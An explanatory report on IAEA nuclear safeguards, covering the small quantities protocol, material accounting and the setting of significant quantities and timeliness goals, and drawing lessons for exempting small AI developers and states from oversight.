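# Small quantities exemptions and significant quantities in IAEA nuclear safeguards, and their lessons for exempting small AI developers and states

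## How IAEA safeguards account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping. States report how much uranium, plutonium and thorium they hold, and inspectors visit to check whether the material is there. Since the 1970s the IAEA has also used two rules about quantity. The small quantities protocol suspends most reporting and inspection for a state that holds very little nuclear material. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded, and inspectors aim to detect losses of that size.

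### The treaty bargain

The IAEA inspected nuclear plants before any worldwide treaty called for it. Its early agreements covered only particular items, such as a reactor that one state had supplied to another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, extended coverage to whole countries. Five of its parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All the others promise in Article II not to make or acquire one.

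Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which verify that it is keeping its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. The safeguards cover all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in all its peaceful nuclear activities, under an agreement that it negotiates with the IAEA. The article also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. A state that accepts inspections can therefore buy reactors and fuel, and Article IV adds a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have offered civilian material or plants for inspection, partly to answer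 the worry that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

A state meets its obligations under Article III through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved on 20 April 1971. In 2024, 182 states had such an agreement in force, according to the IAEA's summary of that year's results. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the treaty still had none at the end of the year. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

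A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all the nuclear material that a state is required to declare, whether or not the state has declared it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) therefore lists three aims for the agency in these states: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Bookkeeping serves the first aim well but the third rather badly, because inspectors have no accounts to audit for undeclared material.

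Safeguards do not cover all nuclear material. They do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures start only when uranium or thorium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Before that point, the state must report only exports and imports to the IAEA, and it need not report those if the material is for non-nuclear use. Safeguards on material end once the IAEA determines that the state has consumed it, diluted it beyond use or made it practically irrecoverable. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that its undertakings do not forbid, such as naval propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. Finally, it may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to fixed limits.

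### Uranium, plutonium and thorium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Neutrons of any energy can split uranium-235, but only fast neutrons can split uranium-238. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in the total (INFCIRC/153's definition also includes uranium-233). The word also refers to the industrial process that raises this share.

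Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Depleted uranium contains less; it is left over from enrichment and is also found in the spent fuel of reactors that run on natural uranium. Low-enriched uranium contains more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%. The IAEA calls uranium at 20% or above highly enriched.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it when a uranium-238 atom captures a neutron and decays twice to become plutonium-239. Thorium similarly becomes uranium-233. Because reactors make plutonium, inspectors are interested in a reactor that runs on natural uranium even if the country has no enrichment plant.

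The IAEA sorts these materials by how much work it would take to make a weapon from them. Highly enriched uranium, uranium-233 and nearly all plutonium are direct-use materials because they could be used in a weapon without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. Plutonium in spent fuel is also direct-use, although the radioactive waste around it makes it slower to extract and use. Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium and thorium are indirect-use materials.

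### Facilities and other locations

Many safeguards rules depend on whether a place counts as a facility. Under INFCIRC/153, the term covers reactors, critical facilities (experimental assemblies that can sustain a chain reaction), plants for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and isotope separation, and separate stores. The definition sets no minimum size for these, so a research reactor is a facility however little fuel it contains. Any other place is a facility if people there customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. If they customarily use one effective kilogram or less, it is a "location outside facilities", such as a university laboratory with a few kilograms of natural uranium.

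The effective kilogram is a weighted unit that puts very different nuclear materials on one scale. Plutonium counts at its actual weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 10% is 100 × 0.1², or one effective kilogram. The weights of weaker materials are multiplied by a fixed 0.0001 or 0.00005. The last column below is calculated with that formula.

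| Material | What it is | IAEA category | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Made in reactors from uranium-238 | Direct use (unless 80% or more plutonium-238) | 1 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 20% uranium-235 or more | Direct use | About 1.2 kg at 90%; 25 kg at 20% |
| Low-enriched uranium | Above natural, below 20% | Indirect use | 625 kg at 4% |
| Natural uranium | About 0.7% uranium-235 | Indirect use | 10 tonnes |
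| Depleted uranium | Below the natural level | Indirect use | 20 tonnes, at 0.5% or below |
| Thorium | Can become uranium-233 in a reactor | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |

### One accounting cycle

When a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement enters into force, the state must send the IAEA an initial report, an official statement of all its nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of that calendar month. The IAEA uses it to open a single inventory for the country, regardless of where the material came from. Every later entry records a change to that opening inventory, so material omitted from the initial report stays missing until somebody finds the omission.

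The country's nuclear sites are divided into material balance areas. An area may be a whole plant or part of one, and its boundary is set where operators can measure the material going in and out. Several small locations can share one catch-all area. Operators record each import, export, shipment and loss. A reactor operator also has to record the plutonium the reactor has made and the uranium it has burned, which change the inventory without crossing the area's boundary. The state sends these records to the IAEA in inventory change reports, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change took place.

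Periodically the operator takes stock, counting and measuring what is physically present. The state then has 30 days to send the IAEA a material balance report, with a list of every batch. The report compares what the books predict with what the operator found, and the gap has a name, material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. Its books should show 1,020 kg. If the operator measures 1,018 kg at the stocktaking, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

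Whether 2 kg matters depends on the kind of plant. At most reactors the material comes in sealed, countable units such as fuel assemblies, so MUF should be zero, and any other figure suggests an accounting mistake or missing material. At plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, the accounts never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks in pipes and filters. The IAEA's reference values for the expected error, which are based on operating experience in the 1970s, are 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel) and 25% for separate waste stores. On a balance of roughly a tonne, 0.3% is about 3 kg, so the fuel plant's missing 2 kg would be unremarkable. At a plant ten times as large, 0.3% is about 30 kg.

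The IAEA does its own check during the stocktaking or soon after. Inspectors reconcile the operator's list of items with the state's report, then count items, weigh containers, take radiation measurements and send samples to a laboratory. They can test a sample of the items instead of all of them, with the sample sized to give a chosen chance of catching a defect, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. Seals and surveillance equipment help monitor the material in the months between visits.

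A state that wanted to cheat could understate what a plant receives, hide a small theft within the normal measurement error, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from a second plant for the length of an inspection. To counter borrowing, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time. It also matches the exports that one state reports against the imports that another reports, and asks about shipments that have no counterpart, but it leaves out unmatched amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity.

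Each year the IAEA uses all of this to draw safeguards conclusions about states, which the Director General reports to the Board. The wording depends on what the IAEA could check. For 2024, it concluded for 75 states with comprehensive agreements that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This broader conclusion is available only to states that also have an Additional Protocol in force, a separate agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. For eight others, the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan, its conclusions covered only the particular items or plants under safeguards. The IAEA drew no conclusion for the remaining 15 states, all of which had the original version of the small quantities protocol.

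The IAEA describes its safeguards conclusions as credible assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. Even credible assurance requires every step of the cycle, and Iran is a current example of what happens when steps are missing. In January 2026, according to an IAEA (2026) report to the Board, the agency warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. By June, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) told the Board that inspectors had been shut out for almost a year from the sites hit by military attacks in June 2025. The agency had lost track of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. None of this shows that Iran diverted anything, but the IAEA can't check its earlier record of the material against what is there now.

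### Ad hoc, routine and special inspections

INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection, which differ in what sets them off and in how far inspectors may go.

Ad hoc inspections are the first inspections under a safeguards agreement. Inspectors use them to verify the state's initial report, to identify what has changed since its date, and to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. To verify the initial report, they may go to any location where the report, or an inspection following from it, indicates that nuclear material is present. This access is broad, but it starts from the state's own declaration.

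Routine inspections are regular audits in which inspectors compare reports with records, verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material, and look into the causes of any MUF. Inspectors have less access than in an ad hoc inspection and may only see the records and go to strategic points that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium above 5% enrichment and a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

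The maximum amount of routine inspection depends on how much nuclear material a plant handles. A plant can receive at most one routine inspection a year if neither its stock nor its yearly throughput exceeds five effective kilograms. For larger reactors and sealed stores, the limit is 50 person-days a year. For other larger plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly limit is 450 person-days or 30 person-days times the square root of the holding in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, so quadrupling the holding at most doubles the limit.

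The IAEA may ask for a special inspection to verify a state's special report, for instance of an unusual loss, or when it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections insufficient to do its job. A special inspection may involve more inspection effort than the routine ones, access to places beyond those already agreed, or both. The IAEA must consult the state first and get its agreement to the extra access, although a separate clause of INFCIRC/153 covers cases where action is essential and urgent.

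### Two questions about size

IAEA safeguards use quantity limits for two separate purposes. The first is to decide who may be spared the checks. The small quantities protocol suspends most of the procedures described above while a state's holdings stay below certain limits, which come from the exemption clause in INFCIRC/153. The second is to set how large a loss the checks must catch where they do take place. Under its facility-based inspection goal, the IAEA aims to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more between two stocktakings.

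The amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon depends on physics and engineering, so the IAEA can estimate it without relying on any one state's honesty. The IAEA knows how much material a particular state holds mainly from the state's declarations and from IAEA inspections, both of which an exemption cuts back.

People designing international agreements on AI face the same two questions. They have to decide which developers and states to exempt from inspection, since most have nowhere near the computing power needed to train the most capable models, and inspecting them all would be expensive and achieve little. They also have to decide how much undeclared training inspectors must be able to detect, since a system that tried to catch every small run would be unworkable.

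## 1970 to 1974: how the exemption for small holders was written

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes no exception for countries without a nuclear industry. A state whose only nuclear material is depleted uranium shielding in a hospital needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement just as much as a state with twenty reactors. When the treaty entered into force in March 1970, the IAEA had to write a model agreement that would suit both.

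Drafting INFCIRC/153 took about a year. A note to *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971), an early reprint of the document, mentions IAEA Board resolutions of 28 July 1970 and 23 February 1971 that allowed the Director General to use earlier material. The Board approved the full text in April 1971.

INFCIRC/153 lets a state exempt small amounts of material from safeguards, while the small quantities protocol relaxes safeguards for a whole country. The IAEA began approving these protocols in 1971, according to *Proactive or Reactive* (Mayhew 2023), a study of past attempts to improve safeguards. The agency published the original standard text only in August 1974, about three years later.

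### Cost, inspectors and membership

The IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the corrected printing of INFCIRC/153, gives no reasons for its exemptions, but its other clauses suggest that cost was a prominent concern for the drafters. Paragraph 6 requires the IAEA to make every effort to ensure "optimum cost-effectiveness". One way it lists is to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material readily made into a weapon, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. A country with a few hundred kilograms of natural uranium and no nuclear plants is far from those stages.

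Under paragraph 15, the IAEA and a member state each bear their own expenses, so the IAEA's budget covers inspections to confirm that a small member still has almost no nuclear material. A state outside the IAEA must reimburse the agency in full. Without some relief, a poor country that had joined the treaty but not the IAEA could have received a bill for an inspection that found no uranium.

The inspectors' time was also limited. INFCIRC/153 already capped routine inspections at one a year for plants with no more than five effective kilograms. That is not much for any single country, but small holders turned out to be most of the treaty's membership. By 2013 more than 100 non-nuclear-weapon states had a small quantities protocol, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013). Visiting each of them once a year would mean more than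 100 trips to places with very little to check, taking time that inspectors could have spent at fuel plants.

For the states, the paperwork was probably the bigger burden. Under a full agreement, even a country with no nuclear material has to set up a national accounting system, respond when the IAEA nominates inspectors, and issue their visas. It also has to negotiate Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules for applying the agreement. The target in INFCIRC/153 is to have these in place within 90 days. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia point out in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that countries with protocols are often developing countries that may have no nuclear legislation or regulator. A lighter agreement was presumably easier for such governments to sign, and the treaty required all of them to sign one.

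The IAEA's 2013 guide gives the protocol's purpose as reducing the burden on states with little or no nuclear activity "while retaining the integrity of the safeguards system". The aim of reducing the burden fits the clauses on cost well. The phrase about integrity is weaker evidence of what anyone thought in 1971, because the IAEA wrote it four decades later, after it had revised the protocol.

### Exempting particular material

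INFCIRC/153 contains two exemptions, in neighbouring paragraphs. Under both, if the state requests an exemption, the IAEA must grant it for material that qualifies.

Paragraph 36 is about what the material is and how people use it. It covers:

- plutonium or enriched uranium in gram quantities or less, when it serves as a sensing component in an instrument;
- nuclear material in non-nuclear activities, such as making alloys or ceramics, if somebody could still recover it;
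- plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope used in heat and power sources.

The condition about recovery separates exemption from termination. The IAEA can permanently end safeguards on the uranium in a ceramic glaze if nobody could practicably recover it. Otherwise, the IAEA only exempts the uranium, and safeguards may return.

The clause has counterparts in national rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations* lists nearly identical categories for which the US government may request an exemption under its voluntary arrangements with the IAEA. Under the US rule, the exempted material must also stay within the quantity limits in the US safeguards agreements.

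Paragraph 37 exempts small amounts of material, whatever their use. The state can choose which material to put forward, and fixed national limits cap the total amount exempted, however much the state owns. A country with 50 tonnes of reactor fuel can therefore ask the IAEA to exempt 100 kg of it, while the rest stays under the full procedures.

The IAEA stops checking material exempted in this way, but it has a record of how much there was at the time of exemption. Its *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the 1974 model for individual states, counts an exemption as a decrease in the inventory and a "de-exemption" as an increase. If a state wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, it has to provide for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again.

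### Counting against the limits

Paragraph 37 sets four limits:

- one kilogram in total of special fissionable material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium (including uranium-233);
- ten tonnes in total of natural uranium and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment;
- twenty tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.5% or below;
- twenty tonnes of thorium.

The Board can raise these amounts, but only for all states alike.

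The one-kilogram limit needs a counting rule, because a kilogram of reactor fuel is much less useful to a weapon-maker than a kilogram of plutonium. Plutonium counts at its actual weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, which is simply the weight of the uranium-235 (and any uranium-233) in it. For uranium between natural and 20%, the rule is weight times five times the square of the enrichment. With enrichment written as a fraction *e*, the total is:

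counted amount = plutonium + (weight × *e*, at 20% or above) + (weight × 5 × *e*², below 20%)

A state whose only nuclear material is 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4% could have all of it exempted. The uranium contains 4 kg of uranium-235 but counts as only 100 × 5 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.8 kg. If the state also had 0.3 kg of plutonium, the total would be 1.1 kg, which is over the limit. It could still request an exemption under paragraph 37 for part of the material, such as all of the uranium and 0.2 kg of the plutonium.

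The factor of five makes the two uranium formulas agree at 20% enrichment, where weight × 0.2 and weight × 5 × 0.2² both equal a fifth of the weight. Below 20%, the squared term makes each gram of uranium-235 count for less as enrichment falls, presumably because less enriched material needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. The table shows how much of each material would use up its limit if the state held nothing else of that type. The figures for enriched uranium follow from the formulas.

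| Material | How it counts | Amount that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Actual weight | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | Weight × 0.9 | About 1.1 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | Weight × 0.2 | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 4% | Weight × 0.008 | 125 kg |
| Natural uranium, with depleted uranium above 0.5% | Actual weight | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | Actual weight | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Actual weight | 20 tonnes |

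For plutonium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, the limit is exactly one effective kilogram, the weighted unit that also helps to decide what counts as a facility. The limit for enriched uranium is stricter. The 125 kg of uranium at 4% that reaches the paragraph 37 limit is only a fifth of an effective kilogram.

The four limits also apply separately, so a state can have a kilogram of plutonium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium at the same time. The limits are more generous for some materials than for others. A kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of what the IAEA later called a significant quantity, while 10 tonnes of natural uranium is a full significant quantity.

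### From exempt material to exempt states

Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 limits how much material a state can take out of safeguards. The protocol applies the same limits to everything the state has, and a state within them is spared most of the procedures. The country with 50 tonnes of reactor fuel can therefore use paragraph 37, but it can't have an operating protocol.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement sets out the basic promises in Part I and the procedures for carrying them out in Part II. The protocol suspends most of Part II but leaves Part I in force, so strictly speaking it doesn't exempt any material. Under Part I, the state still undertakes to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material and has to maintain a national system to account for it. The Board can also still call on the state to take action that is essential and urgent for verification.

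In practice, Part I has little effect without Part II. A state under the protocol must keep track of its material but has almost no duty to report what it finds to the IAEA. Paragraph 37 requires a state to declare its material before asking for relief, whereas the original protocol gave relief first, and the state might never have to make a declaration.

### The 1974 text, clause by clause

The original text is a single page, Annex B of the document that contains the IAEA's standard agreement. It opens with two conditions that the state must keep meeting for the suspension to continue. The state's nuclear material must not exceed the paragraph 37 limits for each type of material, and none of it may be in a facility.

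The second condition excludes many states that would pass the first. Suppose a university runs a small research reactor on 0.9 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The fuel counts as 0.81 kg, which is under the limit, but a reactor is a facility whatever its size, so the state doesn't qualify. The condition can also exclude a state with no reactor. One laboratory might customarily use 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Each amount is within its own limit, but together they make two effective kilograms, which is enough to make the laboratory a facility.

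The condition refers to nuclear material in a facility, not the facility itself. A state could therefore build an entire reactor and keep its protocol in operation until the fuel arrived. The revised text of 2005 closed this gap.

While both conditions hold, the protocol suspends all of Part II except five articles. According to the IAEA's 2013 guide, agreements with these states omit the article corresponding to paragraph 24 of INFCIRC/153, on earlier safeguards agreements, so every later article is numbered one lower than the matching paragraph. The limits that the protocol cites as "Article 36" are therefore those in paragraph 37.

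| Article cited in the protocol | Paragraph of INFCIRC/153 | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing |
| 33 | 34 | Reports on trade in uranium and thorium at an early stage of processing, and the point where full procedures start |
| 38 | 39 | The state and the IAEA must make Subsidiary Arrangements |
| 41 | 42 | The state must provide design information on facilities |
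| 90 | 91 | Rules on which state is responsible for material in transit between countries |

The next clause lets the state combine its reports on early-stage uranium and thorium into one annual report. It also requires an annual report on any imports and exports of purer material, the kind to which the full procedures would normally apply. The original text required no other regular information about nuclear material.

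Almost everything else in the accounting cycle stopped. The state did not have to send an initial report, inventory change reports, material balance reports or special reports of unusual losses, or give advance notice of shipments above one effective kilogram. The IAEA lost the right to make ad hoc, routine or special inspections under the agreement. The exemption procedures in paragraphs 36 and 37 were also suspended, since a state that wasn't reporting its material had no use for them.

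The annual trade report was a poor substitute because it covered imports and exports but not material already in the country. Suppose a state had 9 tonnes of pure natural uranium when its agreement began and then imported another 2 tonnes. It would have 11 tonnes and no longer qualify for the exemption, but it would report only the 2 tonnes, so the IAEA could not have worked out from the state's reports that it no longer qualified.

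The text instead relied on the state to notify the IAEA, either "sufficiently in advance" of exceeding the quantity limits or six months before it was due to put nuclear material into a facility, whichever came first. The stated purpose was to leave time to conclude the Subsidiary Arrangements, so that full safeguards could start promptly. The text sets no fixed notice period for exceeding the quantity limits. For facilities, six months was short notice, since a reactor takes years to build. States still had to provide design information, but the deadlines for new facilities were to be set in the Subsidiary Arrangements, which a state under the protocol would not normally have concluded yet.

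The last clause brings the protocol into force on the same day as the safeguards agreement. Because the suspension began on the first day, the 30-day deadline for the initial report never took effect, and the IAEA had no opening inventory for checking whether the state qualified. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia write that the IAEA would conclude the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility. The Board did not come to regard this as a weakness until 2005.

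### Why uranium concentrate did not count

A country can mine a lot of uranium and still meet the conditions of the protocol. Mills crush the ore and treat it chemically to make uranium concentrate, a powder often called yellowcake. A single mine can produce hundreds of tonnes of concentrate a year, many times the limit of 10 tonnes for natural uranium, but the concentrate usually doesn't count towards that limit.

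Most uranium concentrate does not count towards the exemption limit in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, because that paragraph covers only material "that would otherwise be subject to safeguards". Under paragraphs 33 and 34, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment and has left the plant or process stage that produced it. Most concentrate needs further refining to reach that purity. The definition of nuclear material would not by itself exclude concentrate, since it leaves out only ore and ore residue.

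A mining country with 300 tonnes of uranium in ordinary concentrate and no other nuclear material could have a protocol. Paragraph 34 would require it to report exports of the concentrate to non-nuclear-weapon states, with the quantity, composition and destination, unless the buyer wanted it for specifically non-nuclear purposes. The paragraph would not require the country to report its stock at the mine or its exports to the five nuclear-weapon states.

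Drawing the line at this point is defensible, because nobody can make a bomb directly from yellowcake. A state would first have to refine it, then either enrich it or put it through a reactor and separate the plutonium. Each step takes place in a facility, and the presence of nuclear material in a facility would end the suspension. Counting every drum at every mine would have cost a lot and added little, provided that the IAEA found out when the uranium moved to the next stage. But under the original text, the IAEA relied on the state to report that too.

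The purity test is also awkward to apply in some cases, because mills do not all make the same product. The IAEA's 2013 guide for states with protocols has a chapter on uranium mines and concentration plants, including a section on how to tell whether a concentrate has reached the stage where full safeguards apply. This suggests that the IAEA expected to find mines in some of these states. If a mill's product is pure enough, it counts toward the 10-tonne limit from the moment it leaves the plant or process stage, and the mill could reach that limit within days.

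## The 1970s: how the significant quantity was set and used

INFCIRC/153 sets exact limits for exemptions, with a formula for weighting enriched uranium, but is much vaguer about the losses that inspectors should detect. Paragraph 28 makes the technical aim of safeguards the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", yet the document defines neither "timely" nor "significant quantities". The IAEA settled on figures in the late 1970s and still uses nearly all of them.

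### Where the numbers came from

The figures go back to a United Nations report of 6 October 1967 on the effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons. An IAEA booklet on safeguards, with data up to 1982, cites the report as the source of three "threshold amounts". These are estimates of the nearly pure material needed for a single explosive device: 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The report came out about nine months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so the estimates already existed when the drafters of INFCIRC/153 left "significant quantities" undefined.

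Threshold amounts were not enough for planning inspections, because most material under safeguards is very different from nearly pure uranium-235. It includes fresh fuel enriched to a few per cent, plutonium in spent fuel, and natural uranium. The IAEA needed a figure for each category.

That job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the agency. The group spent several years on it and decided that four things needed numbers: the quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm. It sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005).

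It is less clear who chose the quantities. *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, which the IAEA published in its bulletin in 1980, says that the group had "confirmed on a preliminary basis" values that the agency's staff were already using. The two accounts are compatible if the staff carried over the 1967 thresholds, chose the values for the other categories themselves, and then asked the experts to endorse the result.

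The IAEA presented the goals to its Board of Governors in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 1977, its annual account of what inspectors did and found. In 1980 it published the first edition of the *Safeguards Glossary*. The booklet describes the goals as provisional, for use until the agency developed better ones. The 2022 edition of the Glossary gives the same quantities as the 1980 article.

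The IAEA also acknowledged in the booklet that physical and technical principles alone could not determine the goals, so policy had to play a part. This applies to some of the four numbers more than others. The amount of material a device needs is mostly a technical matter, but how sure inspectors should be of catching a loss depends on what would deter a government and reassure its neighbours, and the IAEA called the second of these a matter of judgement.

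The quantities did reflect one policy choice, which was to focus on governments. IAEA safeguards are meant to check that a state is not acquiring a nuclear explosive, which takes kilograms of material. A national system for guarding material against thieves or terrorists might treat a much smaller amount as significant, for instance because plutonium is so toxic. The agency added that its definition was technical, and that the political importance of one missing significant quantity would vary greatly from country to country.

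### The definition and the values

The IAEA's 2022 Glossary defines a significant quantity as an amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded". The IAEA does not claim that a state with this much material could build a device, or that a state with slightly less could not.

The next table gives the current values. The examples in the last column follow from the values by arithmetic.

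| Material | Significant quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | Four 2 kg containers |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 125 kg of uranium at 20% |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,875 kg of uranium at 4% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | |
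| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | |

For enriched uranium, the significant quantity refers to the uranium-235 it contains, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. The IAEA puts natural and depleted uranium in the same 75 kg category and gives round tonnages for convenience. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, which is close enough to 75 kg because the agency calls the figure approximate.

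The significant quantities for plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium match the 1967 thresholds in weight but cover a wider range of material. The IAEA's 1980 article gives the plutonium threshold as 8 kg of plutonium that is more than 95% plutonium-239. The significant quantity is 8 kg of almost any plutonium, including the less pure plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel. The uranium threshold applied to material enriched to at least 90%, while the significant quantity applies at 20% or more.

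Significant quantities include an allowance for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in converting it and manufacturing components, because inspectors are concerned with the amount that leaves the store. The IAEA therefore warns readers not to confuse significant quantities with critical masses, the smaller amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is three times that for highly enriched uranium, measured by uranium-235 content. The likely reason is that further enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 behind in the depleted waste. The change is abrupt because the IAEA put all of it at 20% enrichment. At exactly 20%, one significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium, but just below 20% it is about 375 kg.

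### Conversion times and timeliness goals

Under a quantity threshold alone, inspectors could discover a loss years after it happened. To decide how soon inspectors needed to detect a loss, the advisory group looked at how quickly a state could use the material. Conversion time is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal components of an explosive device.

The estimates assume that a state already has all the plants it needs, has tested the processes, and has made and tested the non-nuclear parts. They count only the time for conversion and manufacturing, not the time to transport the material to the plant or assemble the device. Few states would be close to this ready, so most would take longer than the estimates.

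The group recommended that detection time, the longest acceptable gap between a diversion and its discovery, be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time. The IAEA took this to mean within a factor of about three. The agency later turned these detection times into timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. The table gives conversion times from the 2022 Glossary beside the timeliness goals from an earlier edition, as Cochran quotes them.

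| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

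The estimated time is longer for irradiated fuel because radioactive waste is mixed in with it. *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, a paper on a proposed ban on producing material for weapons, points out that the remaining work takes much less time once the waste has been removed. The estimates have barely changed since the 1970s. The only visible difference is in the last row, where the 1980 figure was about one year and the current range starts at three months.

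For metal, the one-month goal is three or four times as long as the conversion time. A fully prepared state could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish the components before the next one. Cochran calls the gap puzzling. He also argues that both figures are far too short for diplomacy to work, since the IAEA's staff would have to report to the Board, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone could put pressure on the state.

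The IAEA accepted slower detection for practical reasons. A full stocktaking at a plant that handles powders or liquids means stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes more than seven to ten days. A plant required to do this every seven to ten days would have no time to produce anything. The IAEA booklet gives four stocktakings a year as the practical maximum, and most operators were reluctant to consider more than one or two. The agency insisted on at least one a year, which was enough for natural and low-enriched uranium.

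Inspectors also had to check plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the months between stocktakings. In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed to detect a loss of either material within two to three weeks, a tighter target than the later one-month goal. It used frequent partial inventories at plants where material was moving, and it required inspectors to be present continuously at some larger plants. Spent fuel was easier to monitor because it stays in a pond. Automatic cameras photographed the ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two or three months.

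These measures mainly defend against abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. In protracted diversion, a state takes many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a longer period. The IAEA thought abrupt diversion was less likely, because the next stocktaking would reveal it and a state could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice. Rapid detection helps little against protracted diversion, where the difficulty is noticing the small losses at all.

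The timeliness goals also depend on the state. The IAEA may allow longer intervals if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This makes sense because the short conversion times assume that the state has secret plants ready to convert the material.

### How many items inspectors check

Inspectors measure a random sample of the sealed containers or fuel assemblies in a store, and the significant quantity helps determine the sample's size. The sample must be large enough to give inspectors a good chance of finding at least one dummy if a state has replaced a whole significant quantity with dummies.

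A standard approximation gives the sample size:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here *n* is the number of items to check, *N* is the number in the store, and *d* is the number of items that together make up one significant quantity. *b* is the accepted chance of missing the loss, so a 90% detection probability means *b* = 0.1.

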